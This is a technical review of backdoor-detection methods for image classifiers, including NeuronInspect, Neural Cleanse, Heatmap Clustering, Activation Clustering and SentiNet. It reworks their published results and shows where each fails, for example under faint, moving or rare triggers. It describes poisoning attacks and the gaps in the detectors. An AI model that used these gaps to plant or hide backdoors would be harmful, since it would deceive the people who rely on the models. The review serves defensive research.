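With ten maps, a pixel that is salient 20% of the time counts as 0.497 on average, and one that is salient 90% of the time counts as 0.446. The formula hardly separates the two, although a defender is looking for the second kind.

A trigger region that is salient in every map cannot lower the score. At best, when the number of maps is even, it adds 0. The score is low when nothing else in the maps varies, and lowest when the maps are blank. NeuronInspect may still work if the trigger's region is so strong that ordinary features fall below the threshold, since the target class's maps then contain little that changes. But this is a test for the absence of changing saliency, so a class with no backdoor could also pass it if its maps are weak.

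A measure without the parity defect is easy to build, though Huang and colleagues do not suggest one. It can be the number of pixels that are salient in at least 90% of a class's maps, divided by the average number of salient pixels per map. This ranges from 0 when the maps have no region in common to about 1 when they are all alike, and is defined as 0 when every map is blank. In the table below, each "object" is a different four-pixel region that overlaps nothing else.

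| Salient regions in the maps | XOR score (low = persistent) | Common share (high = persistent) |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, A | 4 | 1 |
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 0 |
| Four blank maps | 0 | 0 |
| Four maps, each with its own object | 16 | 0 |
| Four maps, each with its own object and A | 16 | 0.5 |

The last two rows, which matter most in practice, show an innocent class and a class with a common region, and the XOR score is the same for both. The common share has weaknesses too. It still depends on the saliency threshold, and it would be high for any class whose objects are always in the middle of the image.

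It is hard to tell how much the defect affected the published results, because the paper gives neither the number of images per class nor the threshold. A poster by Huang and colleagues mentions only "a set of few clean examples". If they compared two maps at a time, parity did no harm.

### Finding the class that stands out

NeuronInspect adds up the features with a weight for each:

f = λ₁ f_sparse + λ₂ f_smooth + λ₃ f_persistent

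Huang and colleagues set the weights to 0.1, 1 and 1 for handwritten digits and to 1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs. They don't explain how they chose these values, and a defender who has never seen a backdoored version of the model would have no obvious way to choose them.

The last step is an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the class scores from their median. The anomaly index of a class is its score's distance from the median divided by the MAD. In their version of the test, Wang and colleagues first multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. NeuronInspect considers only classes with scores below the median and flags those with an index above 2.

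If seven classes have scores of 60, 94, 97, 100, 102, 104 and 107, the median is 100, the distances from it are 40, 6, 3, 0, 2, 4 and 7, and the MAD is 4, or 5.93 after scaling. The class with a score of 60 has an index of 6.7, which makes it a clear outlier, while the next lowest has an index of 1.0. The outlier would have increased a standard deviation, but it barely affects the median.

A threshold of 2 is not very strict for a model with many classes. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of untargeted classes would fall that far below the median. A clean model with 10 classes would then have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 classes would have a 63% chance. Real scores may not meet these assumptions, but the calculation shows why a defender would want results from many clean models. Wang and colleagues, who use the same test, wrongly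 flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in a backdoored face-recognition model.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Huang and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They poisoned 1% of the training images. On MNIST, the backdoored models had anomaly indices of 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger, 6.67 for 2 × 2 pixels, 6.22 for 3 × 3 and 6.05 for 4 × 4. NeuronInspect identified the correct target class each time. The clean model's index was 1.77, which is close to the threshold.

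On GTSRB they compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, the system from Wang and colleagues. Neural Cleanse also works from clean images, but it tries to rebuild the trigger. For each class t, it searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

loss(t, f(x(1 − m) + pm)) + λ‖m‖₁

The loss is low when the model assigns the stamped images to class t, and the other term keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the stamped images to t. A class that needs an unusually small mask is suspect. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that has the same effect on all the images when placed at the same coordinates, while NeuronInspect looks only at which regions the saliency maps highlight.

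The 20 backdoored traffic-sign models covered two trigger patterns, two corner positions and five trigger sizes. The anomaly indices for one pattern were as follows.

| Trigger size | NeuronInspect, bottom right | NeuronInspect, upper left | Neural Cleanse, bottom right | Neural Cleanse, upper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3.21 | 3.16 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| 8 × 8 | 4.03 | 3.82 | 2.97 | 2.86 |
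| 10 × 10 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| 12 × 12 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| 14 × 14 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 1.89 | 1.79 |

NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20 models. Neural Cleanse did so in 11. It flagged the target class and one other in two models, only non-target classes in another two, and nothing in the remaining five. The clean model scored 1.34 with NeuronInspect and 1.42 with Neural Cleanse.

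Most of the difference came from large triggers. On a picture 32 pixels wide, the size in Wang and colleagues' tests, a trigger of 14 × 14 pixels covers 19% of the area, and a mask of that size no longer looks unusually small. Huang and colleagues add that such a trigger covers part of the sign, which makes the trigger harder to rebuild. NeuronInspect doesn't need to rebuild the trigger, and it is also faster. On the same graphics card, it took 3.82 seconds against 44.37 for the digits and 54.04 against 556.94 for the traffic signs.

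Neural Cleanse gives the defender more to examine than NeuronInspect does. The triggers that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from models attacked with the BadNets method appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. NeuronInspect only identifies a class, and someone still has to inspect its maps.

NeuronInspect was correct in all twenty cases, which is a strong result for this kind of trigger, but all of the models had the same target class and the same weights for the features. With one clean model per dataset, the experiment also provides very little evidence about how often NeuronInspect would flag a clean model as backdoored.

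### Four corners and a tint over the whole image

The single triggers on GTSRB were always in the bottom right or upper left corner. Huang and colleagues do not state the position for MNIST. They also planted several triggers in one model, all with the same shape, colour and target class, but in different corners. NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse both still detected the backdoor. As the number of triggers grew, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index fell sharply, while NeuronInspect's stayed fairly high.

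This is the closest the paper comes to testing a trigger whose position varies between images. None of the experiments used a trigger placed at a random position in each image.

The result with four corners suggests how NeuronInspect might behave if a trigger could appear in several places. NeuronInspect's images contain no trigger, unlike those SpRAy compares, so its maps can only show where a trigger would have an effect. If a model responds to a sticker in any of four corners, the maps could highlight all four on every clean image, and this pattern would be persistent. If the sticker worked anywhere, the highlighting would presumably spread over the whole image. The maps might still resemble each other, but they would not show a compact region.

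In one experiment close to this case, Huang and colleagues blended a pattern into the entire image at 10% strength. NeuronInspect's index was 2.24, just enough to flag the right class, while Neural Cleanse's was 1.44. This result comes from a single model, and 2.24 is not far above the 1.77 that the clean digit model received.

### Which feature does the work

Huang and colleagues also ran the outlier test on each feature separately, for a traffic-sign model on which the full combination had scored 4.03.

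| Features used | Anomaly index | Classes flagged (the target was 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.03 | 20 |
| Sparseness only | 1.73 | none |
| Smoothness only | 1.36 | none |
| Persistence only | 2.9 | 20, 26, 12 |
| Mean squared error in place of XOR | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| Structural similarity in place of XOR | 1.79 | none |

Persistence was the only feature that found the backdoor by itself, which supports the idea that the target class's map changes less than the others. But it also flagged two clean classes, 26 and 12. Their maps may have been weak, the same part of the sign may have mattered in every picture, or parity may have contributed, but the paper does not investigate the cause. Sparseness and smoothness flagged nothing alone, but adding them ruled out the two false alarms.

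XOR performed better as a measure of persistence than mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, and structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and texture. But only XOR was used with a threshold, and thresholding removes a lot of noise from gradient maps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from XOR itself. A fairer test would compare XOR with a method that applies the same threshold and then counts how often each pixel is salient.

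### Two later tests that disagree

Tang and colleagues ran NeuronInspect on GTSRB with the original weights. They attacked one model with BadNets and another with TrojanAttack, which designs a colourful square to activate a chosen neuron. Both triggers had a fixed position, and both models scored above 2. Neural Cleanse also detected both. The NeuronInspect scores confirm the original finding on other people's models, though on the same dataset and with 20% of the training images poisoned instead of 1%.

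Pang and colleagues got the opposite result. They tested eight kinds of attack, mainly on CIFAR-10's small images, and averaged over ten models for each. NeuronInspect's index for the target class stayed below 2 for all eight. It was 1.28 for BadNets, on which it had done well before, and 1.11 for an attack that puts the trigger in a random position in each training image. Neural Cleanse scored above 2 for six of the eight, including 3.08 for BadNets and 2.44 for the random-position trigger.

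NeuronInspect missed the fixed trigger as well as the moving one, so the 1.11 doesn't prove that moving the trigger defeats the method.

The settings may explain much of the failure. Pang and colleagues weighted sparseness and smoothness at 0.00001 each and persistence at 1, so persistence counted 100,000 times as much as either. In the original traffic-sign experiments, it counted ten times as much. Their weighting is close to using persistence alone, which had already produced false alarms. They also set the saliency threshold to 0. Rectified maps contain no negative values, so any pixel with saliency above zero would count as salient, and the maps of all classes could look almost completely filled in.

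The documentation of their software, trojanvision's *model_inspection*, lists the same values as defaults, along with a sample ratio of 0.1. If that ratio means a tenth of the dataset goes into one chain of XORs, the chain combines thousands of maps, and nearly every pixel that varies between maps is about equally likely to end up 0 or 1.

So the benchmark is poor evidence against NeuronInspect as Huang and colleagues designed it. It does show that the method is fragile, because a group reproducing 14 defences ended up with a version that found nothing. CIFAR-10 may also be harder than GTSRB, where the sign fills most of the picture. These results don't show whether the original weights would have worked on CIFAR-10.

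Neural Cleanse succeeds against randomly placed triggers because it searches for a pattern that has the same effect on many inputs, and it needs only one position where that pattern works. A trigger that works anywhere meets this requirement. A search for a region that is salient in the same position across inputs has little to find when the trigger's position varies.

### One map for a whole class

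*Rethinking interpretation* uses input-agnostic saliency mapping, which builds one map per class from the gradients of many images, so there are no per-image maps to compare.

The method starts from a black picture. At each step it draws 128 sample images, subtracts the current picture from each, and computes gradients that show how to change the pixels to make the model more confident of the chosen class. It averages these gradients over the batch, smooths them over time and uses the result to update the picture. It also caps the picture's overall strength, so that a few extreme pixels cannot raise the model's confidence on their own and recognisable shapes can form. After 650 steps, a refinement stage removes noise using the network's activations, and the cycle runs twice.

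Averaging tends to remove features that matter for only one image, while features that push many images towards the class build up. The method therefore compares images during the computation, whereas NeuronInspect compares them afterwards with an XOR.

The test used three backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. In one, a Nike logo made the model classify images as "castle". The picture for "castle" contained a visible outline of the logo, even though the defender's procedure used no images containing it. Traces of the trigger also appeared for the target classes of the other two models. For a defender, such visual evidence is more convincing than an anomaly index, because a person can recognize a trigger like the logo without a statistical test.

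But the evidence is entirely visual and comes from three models, with no count of how often people would see suspicious shapes in a clean model's pictures. The experiment does not test invisible triggers or compare fixed positions with random ones. The method is also slow. One picture took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 on a modern graphics card, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly 13 days.

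## Heatmap Clustering on traffic signs with a trigger that shifts position

SpRAy has trouble with a trigger that moves because it compares each cell of a heatmap with the same cell of another. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, also cluster heatmaps but use a distance that ignores where in the image the relevance lies. They tested the method on traffic signs with a sticker whose position changed from image to image.

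Heatmap Clustering searches a training set for poisoned images. It assumes the defender already suspects one class and wants to know which of its images contain the trigger.

### From heatmaps to two clusters

The defender first computes an LRP map for every image in the suspect class and adds up the relevance of each pixel's colour channels. They then keep only the most relevant pixels, enough to reach 99% of each map's total relevance.

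In the main experiment, the suspect class was "80 km/h", and the poisoned images were 50 km/h signs with a sticker, mislabeled as 80 km/h. The model can classify a genuine 80 km/h sign by its numerals, but the best evidence for "80" in a poisoned image is the sticker, so most of the relevance should be there.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the maps into two clusters. It starts with two maps as centres, assigns every other map to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Schulth and colleagues use k-means++, a version that tends to choose starting centres far apart. Ideally, one cluster contains the poisoned images and the other the clean ones. In all the published results, the cluster they flag as poisoned is the smaller one.

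### A distance that ignores position

Which maps are "nearer" depends on how we measure the distance between them. Optimal transport, a common way to compare two distributions, treats the relevance in one map as piles of sand and measures the work needed to rearrange them into the other map. Moving a pattern across the image also takes work, which *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls a weakness for matching shapes. According to *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021), Facundo Mémoli introduced the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for this reason.

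The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares two maps using the distances between relevant pixels within each map, weighting each pixel by its share of that map's relevance. It doesn't compare pixel positions across the maps. Shifting or rotating a whole pattern preserves the distances between its pixels, so it doesn't affect the result.

To compare two tables, the method has to decide which pixel in one corresponds to which pixel in the other. Let γ(i, j) be the amount of weight that it matches between pixel i of the first map and pixel j of the second. The distance, in the form that Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023) use in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, is

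GW = min over γ of Σ (d(i, k) − d′(j, l))² γ(i, j) γ(k, l)

Here d is the table of distances for the first map and d′ the table for the second, and the sum runs over all pixels i and k of the first map and j and l of the second. If i matches j and k matches l, the distance from i to k should equal the distance from j to l. The formula adds the squared differences between these distances and takes the matching that makes the total smallest.

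Suppose that three pixels forming a small L, each with a third of the relevance, are in the upper left corner of one map, and that the same L is in the lower right corner of another. Call the pixel at the bend a and the two ends b and c. Both maps have this table:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| c | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Matching a with a, b with b and c with c leaves no discrepancy, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel gives 6 × (1/3)² = 0.67, because six pixels each have a third of the relevance in one map and none in the other.

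If the second map instead has three pixels in a straight line, its table has a 2 where the L's table has 1.41. This difference counts twice, once in each direction, with a weight of 1/9 each time, so the distance is 2 × (2 − 1.41)² / 9, or about 0.08. The table below adds a third shape, an L with arms ten pixels long.

| Compared with a small L in the upper left corner | Squared pixel-by-pixel distance | Gromov-Wasserstein distance |
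|---|---|---|
| The same L, lower right corner | 0.67 | 0 |
| Three pixels in a line, lower right corner | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Three pixels forming an L with arms of length 10, elsewhere | 0.67 | 72 |

The pixel-by-pixel distance is the same in all three cases, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is very small between the two compact shapes and very large between a compact shape and a spread-out one. This helps find a sticker, because relevance is compact on a sticker but spread out across the numerals of a sign.

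K-means also averages the maps in each cluster, and averaging them pixel by pixel would make the clustering depend on position again. Schulth and colleagues instead use a Gromov-Wasserstein barycentre, a table of distances and weights that is as close as possible to all the maps in the cluster.

### What the distance gives up

Heatmap Clustering looks for salient regions with a common shape and does not check whether they have the same position or the same effect on the model. Compact spots of similar shape, such as a sticker, a reflection on the metal and a bolt head, could therefore all give nearly the same table. A clean image whose relevance happened to collect on a small detail could be grouped with the poisoned ones.

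Demetci and colleagues give examples of the same problem with handwritten digits. Turning a 6 upside down produces a 9, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them is zero. Matching digits from two datasets with this distance also mixed up 6 and 2, probably because one is close to a mirror image of the other. *Beyond Procrustes distances* (2026) proposes a variant that can tell mirror images apart. This would help a defender only a little, since a defender needs to detect a sticker whether or not it is reflected.

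There is also a limit to how well the method copes with movement. The distance ignores a shift of the whole pattern, but a sticker that moves across a sign changes its distance from any other relevant pixels. Suppose that 80% of the relevance is on one pixel of the sticker and 20% on one pixel of the sign. If the sticker is 5 pixels from the other point in one image and 10 in another, the distance between the maps is

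2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (10 − 5)² = 8

If 99% of the relevance were on the sticker, the value would be only 0.5. The method is therefore independent of the trigger's position only to the extent that the heatmap's relevance is concentrated on the trigger.

### Fifty signs relabelled as eighty

Schulth and colleagues used GTSRB, the German traffic sign dataset on which Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect, and scaled the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They wanted to attack stop signs, but the dataset has too few to relabel any, so they put a yellow-green sticker on 50 km/h signs and labelled them 80 km/h. They describe stickers of up to 3 × 3 pixels but report detection results only for the largest size.

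The researchers had no outlines of the sign in each picture, so they placed the sticker at random in a central window of 10 × 15 pixels. A 3 × 3 sticker fits into that window in 104 positions, and two stickers placed at random overlap only about 19% of the time. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would therefore find no shared sticker pixels in about four out of five pairs of poisoned images. However, the window covers only about 15% of the picture, so the sticker never reached the edges or corners.

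The model was a cut-down version of the image classifier Inception-v3, with about one million trainable parameters instead of the full version's 24 million.

For comparison, they ran Activation Clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). It also splits a class in two with k-means, but it clusters the activations of a hidden layer, which are intermediate numbers the network computes. The reasoning is similar, in that the network gives a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and the difference should be visible inside the network. Chen and colleagues found nearly all the poisoned images in their own tests, which used digits with 10%, 15% or 33% of a class poisoned and traffic signs with 15% or 33%.

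The comparison may have favoured Heatmap Clustering because Schulth and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the activations to ten numbers per image before clustering. Chen and colleagues also compressed them to ten numbers, but used independent component analysis, which they had found more effective.

### Results for the standard attack

The percentages in the first column are shares of the suspect class, not of the whole dataset. The attack success rate was 100% in every row.

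| Poisoned share of the class | Activation Clustering, true positives | Activation Clustering, false positives | Heatmap Clustering, true positives | Heatmap Clustering, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 46.1% |

At poisoning rates down to 5%, Heatmap Clustering found more than 90% of the poisoned images and flagged almost no clean ones. Activation Clustering found slightly more of the poisoned images at a 10% rate, but it also flagged many clean images. At 15%, about 61% of the images it flagged were clean.

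As a baseline, Schulth and colleagues also clustered the photographs themselves, with 33% of the class poisoned. The better of two versions classified 65.5% of the images correctly, less than the 67% a defender would get by flagging nothing. Clustering the heatmaps worked much better, as it did with the horse photographs.

The results are weaker evidence for the Gromov-Wasserstein distance itself. Schulth and colleagues did not run Heatmap Clustering with a pixel-by-pixel distance or compare a moving sticker with a fixed one under the same conditions. Activation Clustering does nothing special to handle position, yet it found most of the moving stickers when at least 10% of the class was poisoned. Part of Heatmap Clustering's advantage could therefore come from using heatmaps rather than from the choice of distance.

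### Correct labels and faint stickers

A person who looked through the 80 km/h class would notice the 50 signs. A label-consistent attack avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The difficulty for the attacker is that the model can learn such images from their ordinary features and ignore the trigger. The attacker therefore first distorts each image slightly, to make those features less useful:

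x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises L(x′, y, θ₂)

Here y is the correct label, θ₂ are the parameters of a second network the attacker trained, and L is that network's error. The limit ε keeps the distortion small enough for the image to look normal. The attacker then adds the sticker.

| Poisoned share of the class | Average attack success | Activation Clustering, true positives | Activation Clustering, false positives | Heatmap Clustering, true positives | Heatmap Clustering, false positives |
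|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 91.0% | 97.2% | 0% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 15% | 83.2% | 89.2% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 89.7% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 83.5% | 100% | 44.6% | 100% | 45.6% |

Heatmap Clustering again found more of the poisoned images, though the gap was smaller. (The accuracies that the paper gives for the 15% row fit a class with a third of its images poisoned, so that row may really be another run at 33%.)

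They repeated this attack ten times at 33% and at 15%, with different trigger positions and different images. Heatmap Clustering's average true positive rate was above 99% in both cases, and its false positive rate was at most 0.02%. Activation Clustering found 94.4% and 96.6% of the poisoned images on average, but it wrongly flagged 12.8% and 16.8% of the clean ones. Its results also varied much more from run to run. (The paper's table calls its measure of spread a variance and the text calls it a standard deviation, but the gap is large either way.)

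These repeats are the best evidence that Heatmap Clustering is the more reliable method. They also show that a single run can be misleading, since Activation Clustering had no false alarms at 33% in the table above. Schulth and colleagues report no repeats for the standard attack or for shares of 5% and 2%, where repeats would have been most informative.

The faint stickers were a harder test. The attacker adds a fixed amount, the amplitude, to the pixels' colour values or subtracts it from them, instead of replacing the pixels. Colour values run from 0 to 255. All of these tests used the label-consistent attack with 33% of the class poisoned.

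| Amplitude | Average attack success | Activation Clustering, true positives | Activation Clustering, false positives | Heatmap Clustering, true positives | Heatmap Clustering, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 90.4% | 7.1% | 74.1% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 25.7% | 74.3% | 18.7% | 58.5% | 7.1% |

At an amplitude of 64, the attack still worked 78% of the time, and Heatmap Clustering missed a quarter of the poisoned images while Activation Clustering missed a tenth. The paper's claim that Heatmap Clustering "consistently performs better" is therefore too strong. Heatmap Clustering probably did worse here because the model relied less on the sticker, so relevance in the heatmap spread to the sign instead of staying in one compact spot. The sticker's position cannot explain the drop, because it was always ten pixels from the right and bottom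 edges in these tests.

### Why both methods collapse at 2%

With 2% of the class poisoned, the standard attack succeeded every time. Neither method found any of the poisoned images, and both flagged about 46% of the clean ones.

The cause is that k-means has to produce exactly two clusters. The algorithm minimizes the total squared distance between the maps and their cluster centres. *Clustering* (2018) points out that it may split a dense cloud of points because one very large cluster adds a lot to this total. If few images are poisoned, giving them their own cluster reduces the total less than splitting the clean images in half.

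A simplified model shows where the balance tips. Let p be the poisoned share, and suppose that all the poisoned maps are at the same point, a distance D from the average clean map. The clean maps scatter around their average in a bell curve, with standard deviation σ in their widest direction, which is at right angles to the direction of the poisoned maps. Separating the poisoned maps lowers the average squared distance by p(1 − p)D². Cutting the clean maps in half lowers it by about 0.64(1 − p)σ². So k-means separates the poisoned maps only if

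pD² > 0.64σ², or D > 0.8σ/√p

The poisoned maps have to be 2.5 standard deviations from the clean ones when 10% of the images are poisoned, 3.6 at 5%, and 5.6 at 2%. These numbers are only a guide, because Gromov-Wasserstein distances do not follow ordinary geometry exactly. But they fit the results, where Activation Clustering failed at 5% and Heatmap Clustering only at 2%. Heatmaps seem to separate poisoned images from clean ones more than activations do, but not enough at 2%.

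Both methods failed in the same way on the label-consistent attack at 2%, despite a true positive rate of 100%. The algorithm again split the clean images roughly in half, and this time the poisoned images fell into the half that counted as suspicious. The poisoned images stayed together in both attacks, which suggests that their maps still resembled one another. A defender could try splitting each half again, since every split that keeps the poisoned images together roughly doubles their share of the group they fall into. Schulth and colleagues did not test this.

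Other experiments with Activation Clustering confirm that the problem is general. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, poisoned a set of handwritten digits with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger. Activation Clustering found none of the poisoned images when they made up 2.5% of the class, 9.9% when they made up 5%, and 99.4% when they made up 18.6%. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, also describes the tendency of k-means to form clusters of equal size.

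Guo and colleagues replace k-means with DBSCAN, which groups points by density and does not fix the number of clusters in advance, so it does not have to split a clean class in two. They then check whether adding a cluster's typical features to images of other classes changes the model's prediction. At a poisoned share of 2.5%, this method found 90.8% of the poisoned digits with 5.1% false alarms, but it requires a small set of clean images. DBSCAN needs only the distances between points, so it could in principle use Gromov-Wasserstein distances between heatmaps, without barycentres. Chen and colleagues had tried DBSCAN on activations and preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy, but their poisoned shares were all at least 10%.

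Clustering can also fail when a very large share of a class is poisoned. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran Activation Clustering with a rule that flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. When Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the method flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The ten classes are equal in size, so half of the target class was then poisoned, and the smaller cluster was probably too big for the rule.

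This makes percentages from different papers hard to compare. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the target class would take about 100 images, or 0.2% of the dataset. The face-recognition attack described earlier needed far less.

### A known class, one sticker and a slow distance

The defender also has to know which class to search. Because k-means always returns two clusters, running Heatmap Clustering on all 43 classes of traffic signs would flag a large part of every clean class. Schulth and colleagues leave this step to earlier work by Anders and colleagues, whose ranking of classes was reliable only near the top. Of the checks that Chen and colleagues suggest for a split, the most reliable in their tests was to retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model labels the removed images. It would label most poisoned stop signs as stop signs.

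All the stickers in the main experiments had the same shape and size. A trigger that changed shape from image to image could produce maps that are far apart, and a pattern spread over the whole picture would not produce a compact spot. The small network and the single target class are also reasons for caution. Schulth and colleagues propose repeating the experiments on larger networks and a wider range of attacks. Later tests by Guo and colleagues and by Tamang include Activation Clustering but not Heatmap Clustering, so they do not show how well Heatmap Clustering would perform there.

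Larger images would also make the method much slower. Computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance directly takes a number of steps proportional to n⁴ for two maps with n relevant pixels each. Demetci and colleagues describe a known shortcut that reduces this to n³. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, so if the same fraction of them were relevant, each comparison would take roughly 118,000 times as long even with the shortcut. Schulth and colleagues used a faster approximation of the distance and still found their method drastically slower than Activation Clustering on the small signs.

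They suggest running Activation Clustering first and using Heatmap Clustering, which is slower, only if the two cluster sizes look suspicious. But this would give up the main advantage of Heatmap Clustering. With 5% of the class poisoned, Activation Clustering split the images about 39 to 61, which is within the range Chen and colleagues saw for clean classes. The defender would probably have stopped there, although Heatmap Clustering could have found nine out of ten poisoned images.

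## SentiNet and the test of pasting a salient region onto other images

SentiNet needs only one image containing the trigger, whereas the clustering methods need enough poisoned images to form a group. Chou and colleagues designed it for a defender who monitors live inputs. To find a region that has the same effect on many images, whatever its position, SentiNet cuts out the part of a suspicious image that led to the model's answer and pastes it onto about 100 clean images. It then counts how many of them the model gives the same label as the suspicious image.

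SentiNet is the best-known saliency defence. It dates from 2018, and a security workshop published it in 2020. It treats backdoor triggers the same way as adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker computes to fool a model nobody has tampered with. The defender doesn't have to know how the attacker made a pattern, as long as the pattern is compact and works on many images.

### Finding the region

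SentiNet first computes a Grad-CAM map for the model's predicted label and keeps the region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. On a face with a trigger in the corner, this region may include the face as well as the trigger. Pasting both onto another image would make it hard to tell which one changed the model's prediction.

To trim the region, SentiNet looks for other classes in the same picture. The selective search algorithm proposes many segments based on edges and patterns, and the model classifies each one separately. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels other than the original. Chou and colleagues chose two because an ImageNet photograph shows about 1.5 classes on average, and they suggest using slightly more than the average. If a segment leaves out the trigger, the model may well label it with the name of the person in the picture.

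SentiNet then draws a Grad-CAM map for each of these labels and subtracts it from the first region. Suppose that, on a 4 × 4 grid, the map for the attacker's label covers the four central cells and the corner cell (4,4), while the map for the real person covers only the central cells, so subtraction leaves the corner. If a map for another class covers the trigger, subtraction removes the trigger too, so SentiNet also tests the untrimmed region.

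### Pasting the region and the inert pattern

The pasting step works like the attacker's own stamping formula:

t′ = t(1 − m) + xm

Here x is the suspicious picture, m is the mask of the region, and t is a clean test image. The pasted region keeps its coordinates, so a patch from the bottom right corner of x lands in the bottom right corner of t. SentiNet counts the "fooled" images, which are the test images that the model now gives the same label as x.

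A high count doesn't prove that the region is malicious. If x shows a bus that fills most of the frame, pasting that region onto a photograph of a dog produces a picture of a bus, and "bus" is a reasonable answer. SentiNet therefore runs a control in which it fills the same mask with an inert pattern n, to which the model responds only weakly, such as random noise:

t″ = t(1 − m) + nm

SentiNet records the model's average confidence on the images with noise pasted on them. The model stays confident when the noise covers only a small corner, but its confidence drops when the noise covers most of the image and hides the object. A small trigger should therefore score high on both measures, because it changes the label on most test images without covering much of them.

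An attacker who runs the training could make the control unreliable by teaching the model to treat a certain noise pattern as another trigger. Chou and colleagues respond that the defender can choose the pattern after training and check that the model doesn't react to it.

### A trigger and a bus

SentiNet learns from clean images alone how to combine the two measures into one decision. It runs the procedure on these images and plots each one by its two scores. It then divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest points in each, and fits a curve to them. SentiNet classifies a new image as an attack if it falls beyond the curve by more than a small tolerance. Chou and colleagues set this tolerance from the distances of the clean images that fall outside the curve.

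The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the fitted curve allows at most

F = 100 − 90C²

fooled images out of 100, where C is the average confidence with noise in place of the region.

| Region | Share of the picture | Images fooled | Confidence with noise | Limit on the curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a corner | 2% | 96 | 0.93 | 22 | attack |
| Coffee cup | 3% | 4 | 0.92 | 24 | clean |
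| Bus | 60% | 80 | 0.25 | 94 | clean |

A defender who only counted fooled images would have to set a threshold between 80 and 96, and a slightly closer photograph of the bus might exceed it. The control clearly separates the bus from the trigger, because the bus fools the model largely by covering everything else in the image.

The defender fits the curve to clean images and so needs no examples of attacks. But those images have to resemble the ones the model will classify in use. If they show mostly small objects, the curve may be too low for images of large ones.

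### Results by attack

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three models that other researchers had released. The true positive rates below include only attacks that fooled the model.

| Attack | Attacks that fooled the model | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition trojan | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign backdoor | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
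| Two adversarial patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The face-recognition model had a backdoor, installed by changing the network's weights to respond to a specially computed coloured square. When the square was in the bottom right corner of an image, the model identified the person as the actor A.J. Buckley. SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 clean faces. When the inert pattern was a checkerboard instead of random noise, it flagged two clean faces.

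The road-sign model came from Gu and colleagues, who had trained it to misread stop signs with a yellow flower on them. SentiNet detected 114 of 134 attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs.

The adversarial patch made an ordinary ImageNet model classify pictures as a toaster. It covered about a quarter of each picture and appeared in a random position. SentiNet detected 333 of 338 attacks. When a picture had two patches, Grad-CAM marked both 97.4% of the time.

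In the last test, Chou and colleagues printed the patch and filmed it beside a banana in various positions and orientations. The undefended model classified all 610 frames without the patch correctly and misclassified all 541 frames with it. SentiNet's error rates were higher than for the digital patch, but a majority vote over every ten frames gave the correct result for the whole video. This is encouraging for detecting physical attacks, although the test used only one banana and one patch, and neighbouring frames look similar.

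The paper's headline figure is an average true positive rate of 96.22%. That average counts the face trojan twice, once for each inert pattern, and the toaster patch twice, once alone and once in pairs. It counts the road signs once and leaves out the video. Counting the face trojan, the road signs and the single toaster patch once each gives an average of 94.2%.

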